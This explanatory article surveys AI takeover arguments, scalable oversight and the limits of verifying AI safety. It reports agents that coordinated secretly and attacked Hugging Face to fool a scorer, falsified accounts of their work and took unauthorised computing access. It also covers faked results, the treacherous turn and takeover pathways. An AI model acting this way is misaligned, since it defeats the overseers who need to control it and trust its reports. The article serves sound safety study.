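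### The takeover argument

Wrong goals need not be fatal if people can switch the system off and try again. The takeover argument gives reasons why they might not be able to. *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents one of the most pessimistic versions of this argument. MIRI, a nonprofit that has studied the problem since the early 2000s, considers superintelligence very likely to pursue goals, and considers those goals very likely to be wrong. It expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods.

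Some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems, cure diseases or make paperclips will usually do better with more money, computing power and information, and will usually fail if someone switches it off or changes its goal. Bostrom calls these instrumental goals convergent because systems with very different final goals would have reason to adopt them. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking said that a capable system would disempower whatever stood in its way, without needing to hate people. However, this is a claim about what would help a system. It becomes a prediction about what the system will do only if the system plans far enough ahead and pursues its goal strongly enough.

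A misaligned system that was still weak would have reason to behave well. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, getting caught at 0 and continued obedience at 0.2. Attempting a takeover is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 20 per cent. Until its chances are that good, it behaves as a loyal system would, and afterwards its behaviour may change abruptly. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". If loyal systems and patient disloyal ones both pass every test, passing doesn't help developers tell which kind they have built. According to Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, some warning signs are likely, but they could be ambiguous and come when companies have strong reasons to keep building.

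In the third step, the system or a group of its copies gains a decisive strategic advantage. MIRI argues that AI progress will not stop at human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can give an AI ten times the hardware far more easily than evolution can enlarge a brain. AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to outplaying every human in three days. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because a computer can play millions of games against itself with a clear winner each time, which isn't possible with a war or an economy.

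Finally, the failure would be irreversible. Engineers normally learn from accidents, so when a bridge falls, they build the next one differently. A system that had taken over would not let people correct its goal, since a corrected system would no longer pursue the old one. People would therefore have no chance to apply what they learned from the first failure.

How likely all this is depends on how many of the steps hold together. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put rough numbers on a similar argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), looking ahead to 2070:

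| Step, given the ones before it | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build capable systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% |
| Some of the systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
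| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He and MIRI mostly disagree about the third and fifth steps. Anyone who expects wrong goals by default and expects superintelligence to win any conflict will get a figure close to MIRI's.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks without continuous human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills and had not told them to attack anyone outside the test. The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

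OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. While the attack was accelerating, 533 agents were active on the shared message board, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly took part.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers to their test, as early reports had said. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but joined because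 it might help the group.

The agents also organised themselves. One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of their assignments on to others. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that had created the board handed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget as its own ran low. Some agents risked failing their own task by agreeing to experiments meant to get information for the rest. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications of what an agent had done. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated reason was to deceive the scorer, not people.

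OpenAI published a separate report on the full two months when its agents misbehaved. It called the episode the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", as quoted in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The agents had also gained access to a cluster of computers inside OpenAI. The company reported that agents cheated on tests unrelated to hacking, including one with a protein database and another with a spreadsheet, according to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*. That cheating makes it harder to blame all the misbehavior on a test that invited agents to break into systems.

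These accounts have weaknesses. The outside investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, focused on a single week, and could publish non-public information only with OpenAI's agreement. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to read so many records in time. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis had tended to accept the agents' justifications.

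The incident is good evidence for the first step of the takeover argument. As far as anyone has reported, nobody asked these agents to seek allies, access or influence over their evaluators. They did so because it helped with a narrow goal, getting a passing score. The incident is much weaker evidence for the other steps, because the agents did not wait until they were strong and made little effort to hide from people. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer.

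Even the people who investigated the incident find it hard to judge how serious it was. Cotra wrote that, compared with incidents six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The takeover she has in mind would happen through the AI company itself, with agents keeping a hidden operation running, recruiting newer models and gradually taking control of how their successors are developed. "More than halfway" is her impression of how alarming the behaviour looked, not a measurement. The remaining steps may also be the hardest, since defeating governments is far more difficult than cheating on a test for a week.

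Similar but smaller events preceded it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's May 2026 review of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The review documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes faking results or trying to cover their tracks. These cases can't be turned into a rate because nobody has published how many tasks the same agents completed without trouble.

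### Which systems are prone to it

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such tendencies in advance in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They tested 13 leading models for misaligned motives, harmful abilities and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, so a model with great ability but almost no harmful motive gets a low total. They define power-seeking as a subgoal that a model adopts to serve an assigned objective, which makes the idea of instrumental goals testable.

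They then ran each model through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure when the model completed a harmful objective without the monitor catching it. The models' total scores correlated with their failure rates at 0.84 (1 would be a perfect correlation), and the correlation across individual scenarios was 0.57. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, so ability alone did not explain the risk. But in the Qwen models, switching on extended reasoning both improved ability and strengthened misaligned motives.

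The prediction is less independent than it looks because Huang and colleagues built the simulated cases from the same list of motives and abilities that they used for the scores. All the failures also took place in contained simulations that they designed to bring out such behaviour. The study supports the view that models differ in how readily they misbehave, but it cannot show that any of them would attempt a takeover.

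### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF, connected the Hugging Face incident to the wider argument in three Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke for himself. Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reproduces the lectures with an introduction.

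Christiano uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that even a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the United States army. He thinks the risk of this happening within three years is high. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would count a takeover as a disaster even if everyone survived, because humanity would no longer govern itself. His forecast is broader and less certain than MIRI's expectation of extinction.

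His explanation begins with training. Developers reward models for high scores, and some models learn to cheat to get them. Punishing the cheating works only when developers catch it, so the punishment can teach models to cheat more cleverly. A stronger system with the same habit might treat people as the main threat to its score, since they can find the cheating and stop it. According to Wiblin's summary, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but the agents did not see humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

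Christiano also described a possible conflict in which AI systems gain control of one company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies (El Diario de Sonora, *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA*, 2026). Shutting them down could be difficult for political as well as technical reasons. He also said the public might not know whether a government was stopping a dangerous AI or abusing its power (Gibbs, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, 2026).

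Christiano's estimates are for different events. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 50 per cent if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, but hopes the real figure is much lower because they will not. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports his estimate of a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year. This last estimate concerns what such a system could do, not whether it would try. Christiano says that all these figures are personal judgements and that no quantitative model supports them.

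Much of Christiano's urgency comes from the speed of recent progress. Infobae reports that he described a test made up of freelance jobs of about ten hours each. He says AI systems completed fewer than 2 per cent of them acceptably a year earlier and now complete around 40 per cent. He also claims that AI made more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than mathematicians had made in the previous decade. If machine learning research went the same way, each generation of AI could speed up the development of the next. Christiano now gives sustained acceleration a chance of about two in three. He concedes that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

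Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same dangers ten years ago. The argument has changed little, but in 2016 nobody could support it by pointing to an AI system that had broken into another company's computers to improve its test score. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano describes the harm from such incidents so far as "very small-scale", and his case depends on what happens when much stronger systems fail in the same way.

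### What sceptics say

One common objection is that thinking alone does not give anyone power over the physical world. Kevin Kelly's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) calls the belief that it does "thinkism", and argues that no amount of reasoning can reveal how cells age without experiments on real cells, which take time. The same applies to new weapons and the factories that would make them. An AI that killed everyone before robots could run power stations and chip plants would also lose the electricity and chips it needs.

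This is a strong objection to an overnight takeover through some invention nobody has thought of. It is weaker against slower routes, because a system could earn money, hire people, break into computers and use existing factories without any new science. Needing people's labour would also give it a reason to keep them alive and cooperative for a time, which fits the step about good behaviour while weak. Physical bottlenecks would therefore give people more time, but that would help only if they noticed the danger and acted.

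The need for experiments also differs between fields. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, so fast progress in mathematics and software does not show that biology or manufacturing will speed up as much. AI research falls in between, because its experiments run on computers but the large ones are slow and expensive.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), separate capability from power. They argue that people will not put an AI system in charge of anything important until it has proved reliable in less important work, and that a system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail long before then. This is a good answer to Bostrom's smiling faces example, but a weaker one to a system that passes the early tests in order to gain power later. The Hugging Face incident weakened the argument further because the agents reached computers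 that nobody had trusted them with, although what they took was tiny compared with control of a country.

The takeover argument requires only that an AI have a goal that control would help it achieve. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun objected in 2019 that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, which in humans comes from evolution, but the argument does not depend on such a drive. The agents in July attacked a company to pass a test, with no evident aim of ruling anyone.

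Other critics have attacked the quality of the evidence. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared studies of scheming AI with 1970s experiments in which researchers claimed to have taught apes language. They complained of anecdotes, missing control conditions and scenarios that steered models towards bad behaviour. Their warning against reading human motives into a model's words still applies to the Hugging Face transcripts. But later events contradict any claim that serious misbehaviour appears only when researchers contrive it. OpenAI had set out to measure hacking skill and did not expect the collaboration. The work on the message board and the freelance test also contradict the objection that AI agents cannot manage long or coordinated projects.

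Chin (2025) complains in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that writers usually describe extinction from AI vaguely, without a step-by-step path from present systems to catastrophe. Christiano and Cotra have offered such paths, but with much less detail about the later stages. They describe in some detail how agents might hide inside a company, but say far less about how those agents would defeat an army.

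The sceptics' best remaining point is that no public evidence shows an AI system pursuing a goal of its own across different tasks over a long period. A takeover of the kind MIRI fears needs a system, or a succession of systems, that keeps the same aim for months or years and through many changes of circumstance. The July agents came closest, because their project outlived individual agents, but it lasted only days and its purpose was to pass one test. Evidence of a lasting goal would be hard to find if a system was hiding the goal, so the lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring. Very capable systems may also make errors that do not reflect any stable goal, and those errors would be dangerous for other reasons.

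## Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors

A takeover is much less likely if people can spot dangerous or faulty work before they rely on it. With a superintelligence, they would have to judge work that they could not do themselves. Scalable oversight refers to methods that less capable supervisors, human or AI, use to check the work of more capable systems.

### When checking is easier than doing

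Many problems are much harder to solve than to check. A computer can't feasibly find a working plan among 2³⁰⁰ combinations by trying them all, but testing one proposed plan can take a fraction of a second. A superintelligence might find a plan by a method nobody else understands, and an ordinary laptop could still confirm that the plan works.

Mathematics is the clearest current case. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an internal model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) reports that the maintainers withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. The Lean check confirms that the stated theorem follows from the axioms, but people still have to decide whether it is the theorem they wanted. For instance, OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes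 equations, which describe how fluids flow, assumes that an outside force acts on the fluid, so it does not settle the case without one.

Checking loses its advantage when the claim is that something is absent. One bad input proves that a program has a flaw, but tests can prove that it has none only if they cover every input. A 64-bit input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

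Supervisors also have to wait for results before they can check some kinds of work. An engineer can calculate in advance whether a bridge will carry its load, but the effects of a new school curriculum take decades to appear. In other cases the supervisor lacks the concepts to follow the work, as a medieval physician would if given a paper on gene editing.

A supervisor's mistakes matter more when the system being supervised is more capable than the supervisor. If developers train a system to win a reviewer's approval, approval becomes a proxy for good answers, and by Goodhart's law the system will tend to produce more bad answers that the reviewer mistakenly approves. Checking present behaviour also reveals little about a system that will behave well only until it is stronger, and even an easy check is useless once institutions stop carrying it out.

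### A formula for the supervisor's chances

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated supervision as a game between a supervisor and a usually stronger opponent that tries to get past it. They rated both sides with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. The supervisor's chance of success is

p = 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400)),

where the gap is the opponent's rating at this particular game minus the supervisor's. With equal ratings the chance is 50 per cent. If the opponent is 400 points ahead it is one in eleven, or about 9 per cent, and if the supervisor is 400 points ahead it is about 91 per cent. The numbers 10 and 400 are conventions from chess.

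Skill at supervising is different from general ability, and Engels and colleagues propose a simple relationship between the two. Below some minimum general ability, a model cannot play the game at all, and its skill rating stays at a low plateau. Above that minimum, the rating rises linearly with general ability, then levels off once the model plays as well as anyone can. The slope of the rise is the number of points of skill that each point of general ability adds.

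Engels and colleagues tested this with a game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. They asked language models to write programs that play it. The programs' ratings roughly followed the predicted shape, with some deviations among the weaker models.

The counting game also shows how the upper plateau can help a supervisor. A player who moves first from zero and ends successive turns on 1, 6, 11 and 16 always wins, so a child who goes first and knows this strategy will beat a superintelligence. If every oversight task had a ceiling within human reach, greater capability would not make supervision any harder, but nobody knows how many tasks have one.

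### Supervision in a chain

When the capability gap between supervisor and system is too large for one step, developers could try to cross it in several. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Because every step has to succeed, they calculate the overall chance of success by multiplying the chances for each step.

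Suppose the final system is 400 points ahead of the first supervisor in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the task on either side. Suppose also that the task gives a supervisor a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. If the first supervisor oversees the final system directly, in a single step, the gap in general ability cancels this advantage and the supervisor succeeds 50 per cent of the time. With two equal steps, each supervisor is 200 points behind in general ability but 200 points ahead at the task, so each step succeeds 76 per cent of the time and both succeed about 58 per cent of the time. With four equal steps, each succeeds 85 per cent of the time and all four succeed about 52 per cent of the time.

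The table extends the example to other cases. The figures are worked examples from the paper's equations, not results that Engels and colleagues report.

| Number of steps | 400-point gap, task favours supervisor by 400 | 400-point gap, no advantage | 800-point gap, task favours supervisor by 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% | 25% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% | 33% |
| 10 | 31% | under 0.1% | 23% |

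Shorter steps are safer, but only up to a point. Even if the two systems had the same general ability, a supervisor given a 400-point advantage by the task would still fail 9 per cent of the time. Each further step therefore adds its own risk, and beyond some number the extra steps do more harm than good. If the task gives the supervisor no advantage, even the smallest step succeeds at most half the time, and adding steps only adds more chances to fail.

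Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is best when slopes are equal and the task favours neither side. When the task overwhelmingly favours the supervisor, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of gap in general capability. A chain can therefore extend a supervisor's existing advantage over a wider gap, but it cannot create that advantage. Developers would have to find tasks that favour the supervisor before building the chain.

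### Results from four games

Engels and colleagues then had language models play four games that imitate parts of real supervision. They used the fitted slopes to estimate how often the best possible chain would succeed across a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | Supervisor's role | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers trying to identify a hidden opponent | Helps both sides, supervisors more | 13.5% |
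| Debate | Judge of two debaters who defend opposite answers | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Reviewer looking for a hidden flaw in a program | Helps the opponent much more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitor of a fictional AI company's system | Helps the monitor, not the opponent | 9.4% |

The estimated success rate for debate is far higher than for the other games but barely above chance, because a judge who chose a side at random would be right 50 per cent of the time. Random play almost never wins the other games. Success rates generally fall as the capability gap grows. Better models were better judges on a set of questions about common misconceptions, but not much better on a set of yes-or-no questions.

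The results for hidden flaws are less worrying than they first look, because stronger models did better mainly by writing working programs more often. Among working programs, the stronger models' flaws were no harder for reviewers to detect. Much of the improvement should stop once every model can write working code.

Other industries are held to far lower failure rates. Engels and colleagues cite American standards of less than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft and less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation for a nuclear reactor. Supervision that failed half the time would be unacceptable by these standards, although the games are too artificial for us to estimate a failure rate for real systems from them.

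The models misbehaved because their instructions told them to play a role. A model that invents an escape in a story might not be able to carry one out, or might never try. The experiments also used models from 2024 and 2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. The measure of general ability came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, so it partly reflects what people like to read. In the debates, the two sides always opposed each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

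The models played only single steps, and Engels and colleagues calculated the results for whole chains by extending the fitted lines and treating the steps as independent. But real supervisors may share weaknesses with the systems they check, particularly if one company trained both on similar data. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack took this risk by relying on one of the models involved.

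### A race between capability and oversight research

Even if supervisors have an advantage today, they could lose it if AI improves faster than the methods for checking it. Li and colleagues built a mathematical model of this race in October 2026. AI capability is A, oversight capability is S, and AI systems do the research on both. A fixed share θ of their labour goes to oversight and the rest goes to making AI more capable:

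dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × [(1 − θ)kA]^λ

dS/dt = c′ × S^(1−β′) × [θkA]^λ′

The constants c, c′ and k set the overall speeds. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. The primed symbols are the equivalents for oversight research.

The outcome depends on the difference λ − β. If it is positive, each improvement in AI speeds up the next so much that A reaches infinity in a finite time. Physical limits would prevent this, so infinity here stands for an extremely rapid rise. Li and colleagues illustrate the model with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39.

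As capability approaches that point, the ratio S/A falls towards zero if λ′ − β′ is smaller than λ − β, and rises without limit if it is larger. If the two differences are exactly equal, the ratio settles at a level that depends on the share θ. For example, with λ′ = 1.2 and β′ = 1.0, the difference for oversight is 0.2, which is less than 0.39, so oversight falls behind whether it receives 5 per cent of the labour or 95 per cent. A larger share multiplies the labour by a constant, but the exponents determine how growth compounds, which outweighs any constant near the explosion.

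Oversight might not keep up even if capability growth slowed. In another example, Li and colleagues move an increasing share of the labour to oversight, just fast enough to turn the explosion in capability into exponential growth. If capability and oversight both start at 1, oversight has grown only about 140-fold by the time capability has grown 10,000-fold, even though 99 per cent of the labour then goes to oversight. In this example, oversight research has much lower returns to labour than capability research, and its improvements get harder to find more quickly.

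Li and colleagues warn against reading this as proof that spending on safety is useless. More oversight research can still gain time and improve supervision over any limited period, which is all that matters if physical limits stop capability from growing. They also point out that they are assuming S/A measures whether oversight is adequate. For example, a supervisor who knows how to win the counting game does not need to improve, however capable the opponent becomes.

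The model also assumes that AI systems do honest work on oversight research, but their honesty is one of the things supervisors would need to check. Its most useful conclusion is that the returns to oversight research matter as well as the budget for it. Li and colleagues recommend measuring these returns, and their own values for oversight are only illustrative.

### Whether anyone can prove a system safe

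Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that certainty about a superintelligence's behaviour is impossible in principle. They consider a perfect harm checker, which would read any program and its input and determine, always correctly and in finite time, whether running the program would harm people. Their proof that no such checker exists builds on Turing's 1936 result about whether programs stop:

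1. Take any program T and any input. Write a new program that runs T on that input in isolation and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
2. The new program harms people exactly when T stops.
3. A perfect harm checker could therefore determine whether T stops.
4. Since no program can do this for every T, no perfect harm checker can exist.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends the same conclusion to other properties. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property that some programs have and others lack. Even if someone had defined alignment exactly, it would be such a property. To apply the proof to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and that its input includes the state of the world.

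*On Controllability of AI* (2020), although pessimistic about confining powerful systems, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, develop this into a reply. Developers can start with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the guarantee, so they do not need to judge every program that anyone could write. They could build infinitely many systems this way.

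An ordinary neural network always stops, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations. Someone could therefore test it on every possible input in principle, but rarely in practice. Melo and colleagues suggest instead adding a filter, a separate program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The system's final output then always meets the filter's criteria, but nobody knows how to write criteria that capture what people want.

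This guarantee can fail when an agent runs a network repeatedly. Each answer might pass the filter while the sequence does harm, and the agent might never stop. Melo and colleagues propose a fixed limit on the number of steps, after which the agent must enter one of a few final states that experts have examined. They acknowledge that their proposal makes it possible to decide whether the system is aligned but doesn't ensure that it is.

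Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply. They argue that formal proofs of safety work for narrow programs such as train schedulers, but that a system that helps with epidemics or poverty needs broad abilities and information about the whole world. But this difficulty is practical, and the theorem does not show that it is insurmountable.

The theorem also depends on a demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if the control blocks its harmful actions and permits all the others. The proof does not rule out a checker that could also answer "not sure" and would then block the action. Such a checker would block many harmless actions too, so its practical value depends on how much useful work a system could still do under it.

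People can sometimes settle particular cases of an undecidable problem, as they did with the "busy beaver" programs that Alfonseca and colleagues use as a comparison. A busy beaver is a very simple program that runs for as many steps as possible before stopping, given a fixed number of internal states. No general method can identify all of them. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the record for five states was 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had managed to prove that about 40 other programs never stop. In 2024, an online collaboration settled those cases and proved that no five-state program can beat the record. However, the proof came 35 years after the record was set in 1989, and these programs are tiny compared with any AI system.

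### Trusting a successor

A system that rewrites itself or designs its replacement could undo the work of its supervisors unless each version keeps the goals and safeguards of the one before. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the hardest form of this problem, in which an AI system must build a successor that is more intelligent than itself but still trustworthy and helpful. This can go wrong even if the successor isn't malicious, because the system that builds it may not fully understand its own goals.

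Researchers say a property "tiles" if an agent has no reason to change it in later versions of itself, so the property repeats like tiles on a floor. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling for agents that act only on mathematical proof and found that a theorem by the logician Martin Löb was an obstacle.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, explains the obstacle with a machine that may act only after it has proved some statement A, for example that a new component is safe. The machine builds an assistant that reasons by exactly the same rules, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine ought to be able to act on this. But the report establishes only that the rules can prove A, and to conclude that A is true the machine needs a further principle:

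If the rules can prove A, then A is true.

By Löb's theorem, a consistent set of rules that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if these rules prove this statement, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The machine therefore has to obtain the assistant's proof and check every line, even though both reason by the same rules.

Approving a successor is even harder, because the machine has to decide before the successor has proved anything. It would need the principle for every statement the successor might later act on. A stronger set of rules can prove a weaker set reliable, so the machine could safely approve a successor that used weaker rules. But if every generation did the same, each could prove less than the one before.

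Weaver shows that letting the machine act whenever it can prove that a proof of A exists is not enough to solve the problem. The machine might prove that, for every number n, the rules can prove component n safe, and still be unable to conclude that all the components are safe. His solution uses the weaker idea that a statement is "assertible" if there is a perfect justification for it. A system with suitable axioms can prove that everything it proves is assertible, but it cannot in general infer that an assertible statement is true. If the original rules are sound, the additional axioms never lead it to prove anything false in arithmetic.

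The obstacle affects more than mathematical proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which researchers use in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves. It offers two logics that avoid the problem.

Modern AI systems do not wait for proofs before they act, so the obstacle may not apply to them directly. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use this in *Understanding Trust* (2025) to sketch some first positive results. They consider an agent that chooses its response to every possible situation in a single decision, and assume its success depends only on its outward behaviour. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, another plan produces the same behaviour without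 the rewriting. The two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because no realistic agent can plan everything at once, and a useful result must also cover successors whose actions their makers cannot predict. They proved a similar theorem for agents that decide one situation at a time, but it in effect assumes that the agent already expects its decisions to fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They describe the results as mathematical sketches that are far from practical use.

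Even a complete solution would help only if the original goals were right. A system that reliably passed on a wrong goal could be harder to correct than one whose goals changed over time.

### Goals that lose their meaning

A system can also keep the wording of its goal but lose track of what the words refer to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an "ontological crisis", where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists in the world. In its example, an agent that has learned classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum mechanics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. It cannot use its goal to compare outcomes in the new model until it translates the goal into that model's terms.

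People have faced similar problems. For centuries, doctors took a stopped heart as the sign of death. Once ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had died, doctors had to decide whether death meant the loss of heartbeat or of brain function. More facts about hearts and brains could not settle this, because doctors had never needed to separate the two.

One way to avoid an ontological crisis is to define the goal by the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because developers care about the world, and the agent might manipulate the signal instead. He proposes translating the goal from the agent's old model of the world to its new one by matching their structure. The method pairs old states with new ones so that the two models' predictions about the results of actions are as similar as possible,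 as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and aims to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five positions. The method matched the old right-hand end with the new one and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. So the agent would still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

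The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached either end. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and would take too much computation for large models. His search also produced several different answers, and he reported the best of ten runs.

Temperature is one of the less worrying examples, because physicists still use the concept after a century of quantum mechanics. Most everyday concepts would probably survive a better theory in the same way. The danger is greater in situations that only a very capable system could create. A goal of protecting people, for example, does not specify whether an exact computer simulation of a person counts as a person. Supervisors might also be unable to check the translation, because they may not understand an ontology that an AI system has learned as well as programmers understand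 one they designed.

### Errors over many generations

Small risks of error accumulate over generations of AI systems. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the right goals, and the chances are independent, the probability that 50 generations all do so is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. For that probability to be 99 per cent, each generation's chance of failure would have to be about 1 in 5,000.

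*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a 2013 paper, concentrates on proof mainly because the risk from repeated self-modification could accumulate. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that introduced the paper, argues that self-modification should not add a significant independent chance of catastrophe each time. Ordinary testing cannot easily provide that assurance. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 5,000 takes about 15,000 trials without a failure, and nobody could safely run them if one failure could be catastrophic. A proof has no separate chance of failing at each step if its assumptions are true. The post acknowledges that its mathematics is very far from how a realistic AI system would work.

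Engels and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to supervision. If each round has a probability p of permanently losing control, people have an even chance of still being in control after

ln(1/2)/ln(1 − p)

rounds. With p at 1 per cent this is about 69 rounds, and with p at 10 per cent it is between six and seven. If developers produced a new generation every four months, these would last about 23 years and just over two years. Better supervision would extend the time, and so would longer intervals between generations.

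These calculations assume that nobody repairs an error. If supervisors caught and reversed half of the failures in the 99 per cent example, the chance of getting through 50 generations would rise from 61 to about 78 per cent. The calculations also assume that failures are independent, but they may share a cause. A method that has preserved the right goals 20 times is more likely to work the next time, although a much more capable successor could expose a weakness that earlier ones had not.

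Small changes in a goal need not be failures in themselves, but they can accumulate. If 50 changes of the same size are each equally likely to go in either direction, they partly cancel, and their total is typically about seven times the size of one change. If they all go in the same direction, the total is 50 times as large as one change. A training method that rewards the same wrong proxy in every generation would tend to push the changes in the same direction.

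## Failures that follow no consistent goal

Mistakes can cancel out or add up, as small changes in a goal can. If a superintelligence had a wrong goal, its mistakes would all serve that goal, and people would face a determined opponent. Unrelated mistakes would make it more like a chemical plant with a poor safety record. It could still kill many people, but one failure would not set up the next.

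Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google Brain, argued that fears of misalignment depend on the assumption that a machine will be "supercoherent", meaning that all its behaviour serves a single goal. He called humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, a "hot mess" of inconsistent and self-defeating behaviour. His hot mess hypothesis is that behaviour becomes less coherent as intelligence increases. If so, very capable AI systems would be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to take over.

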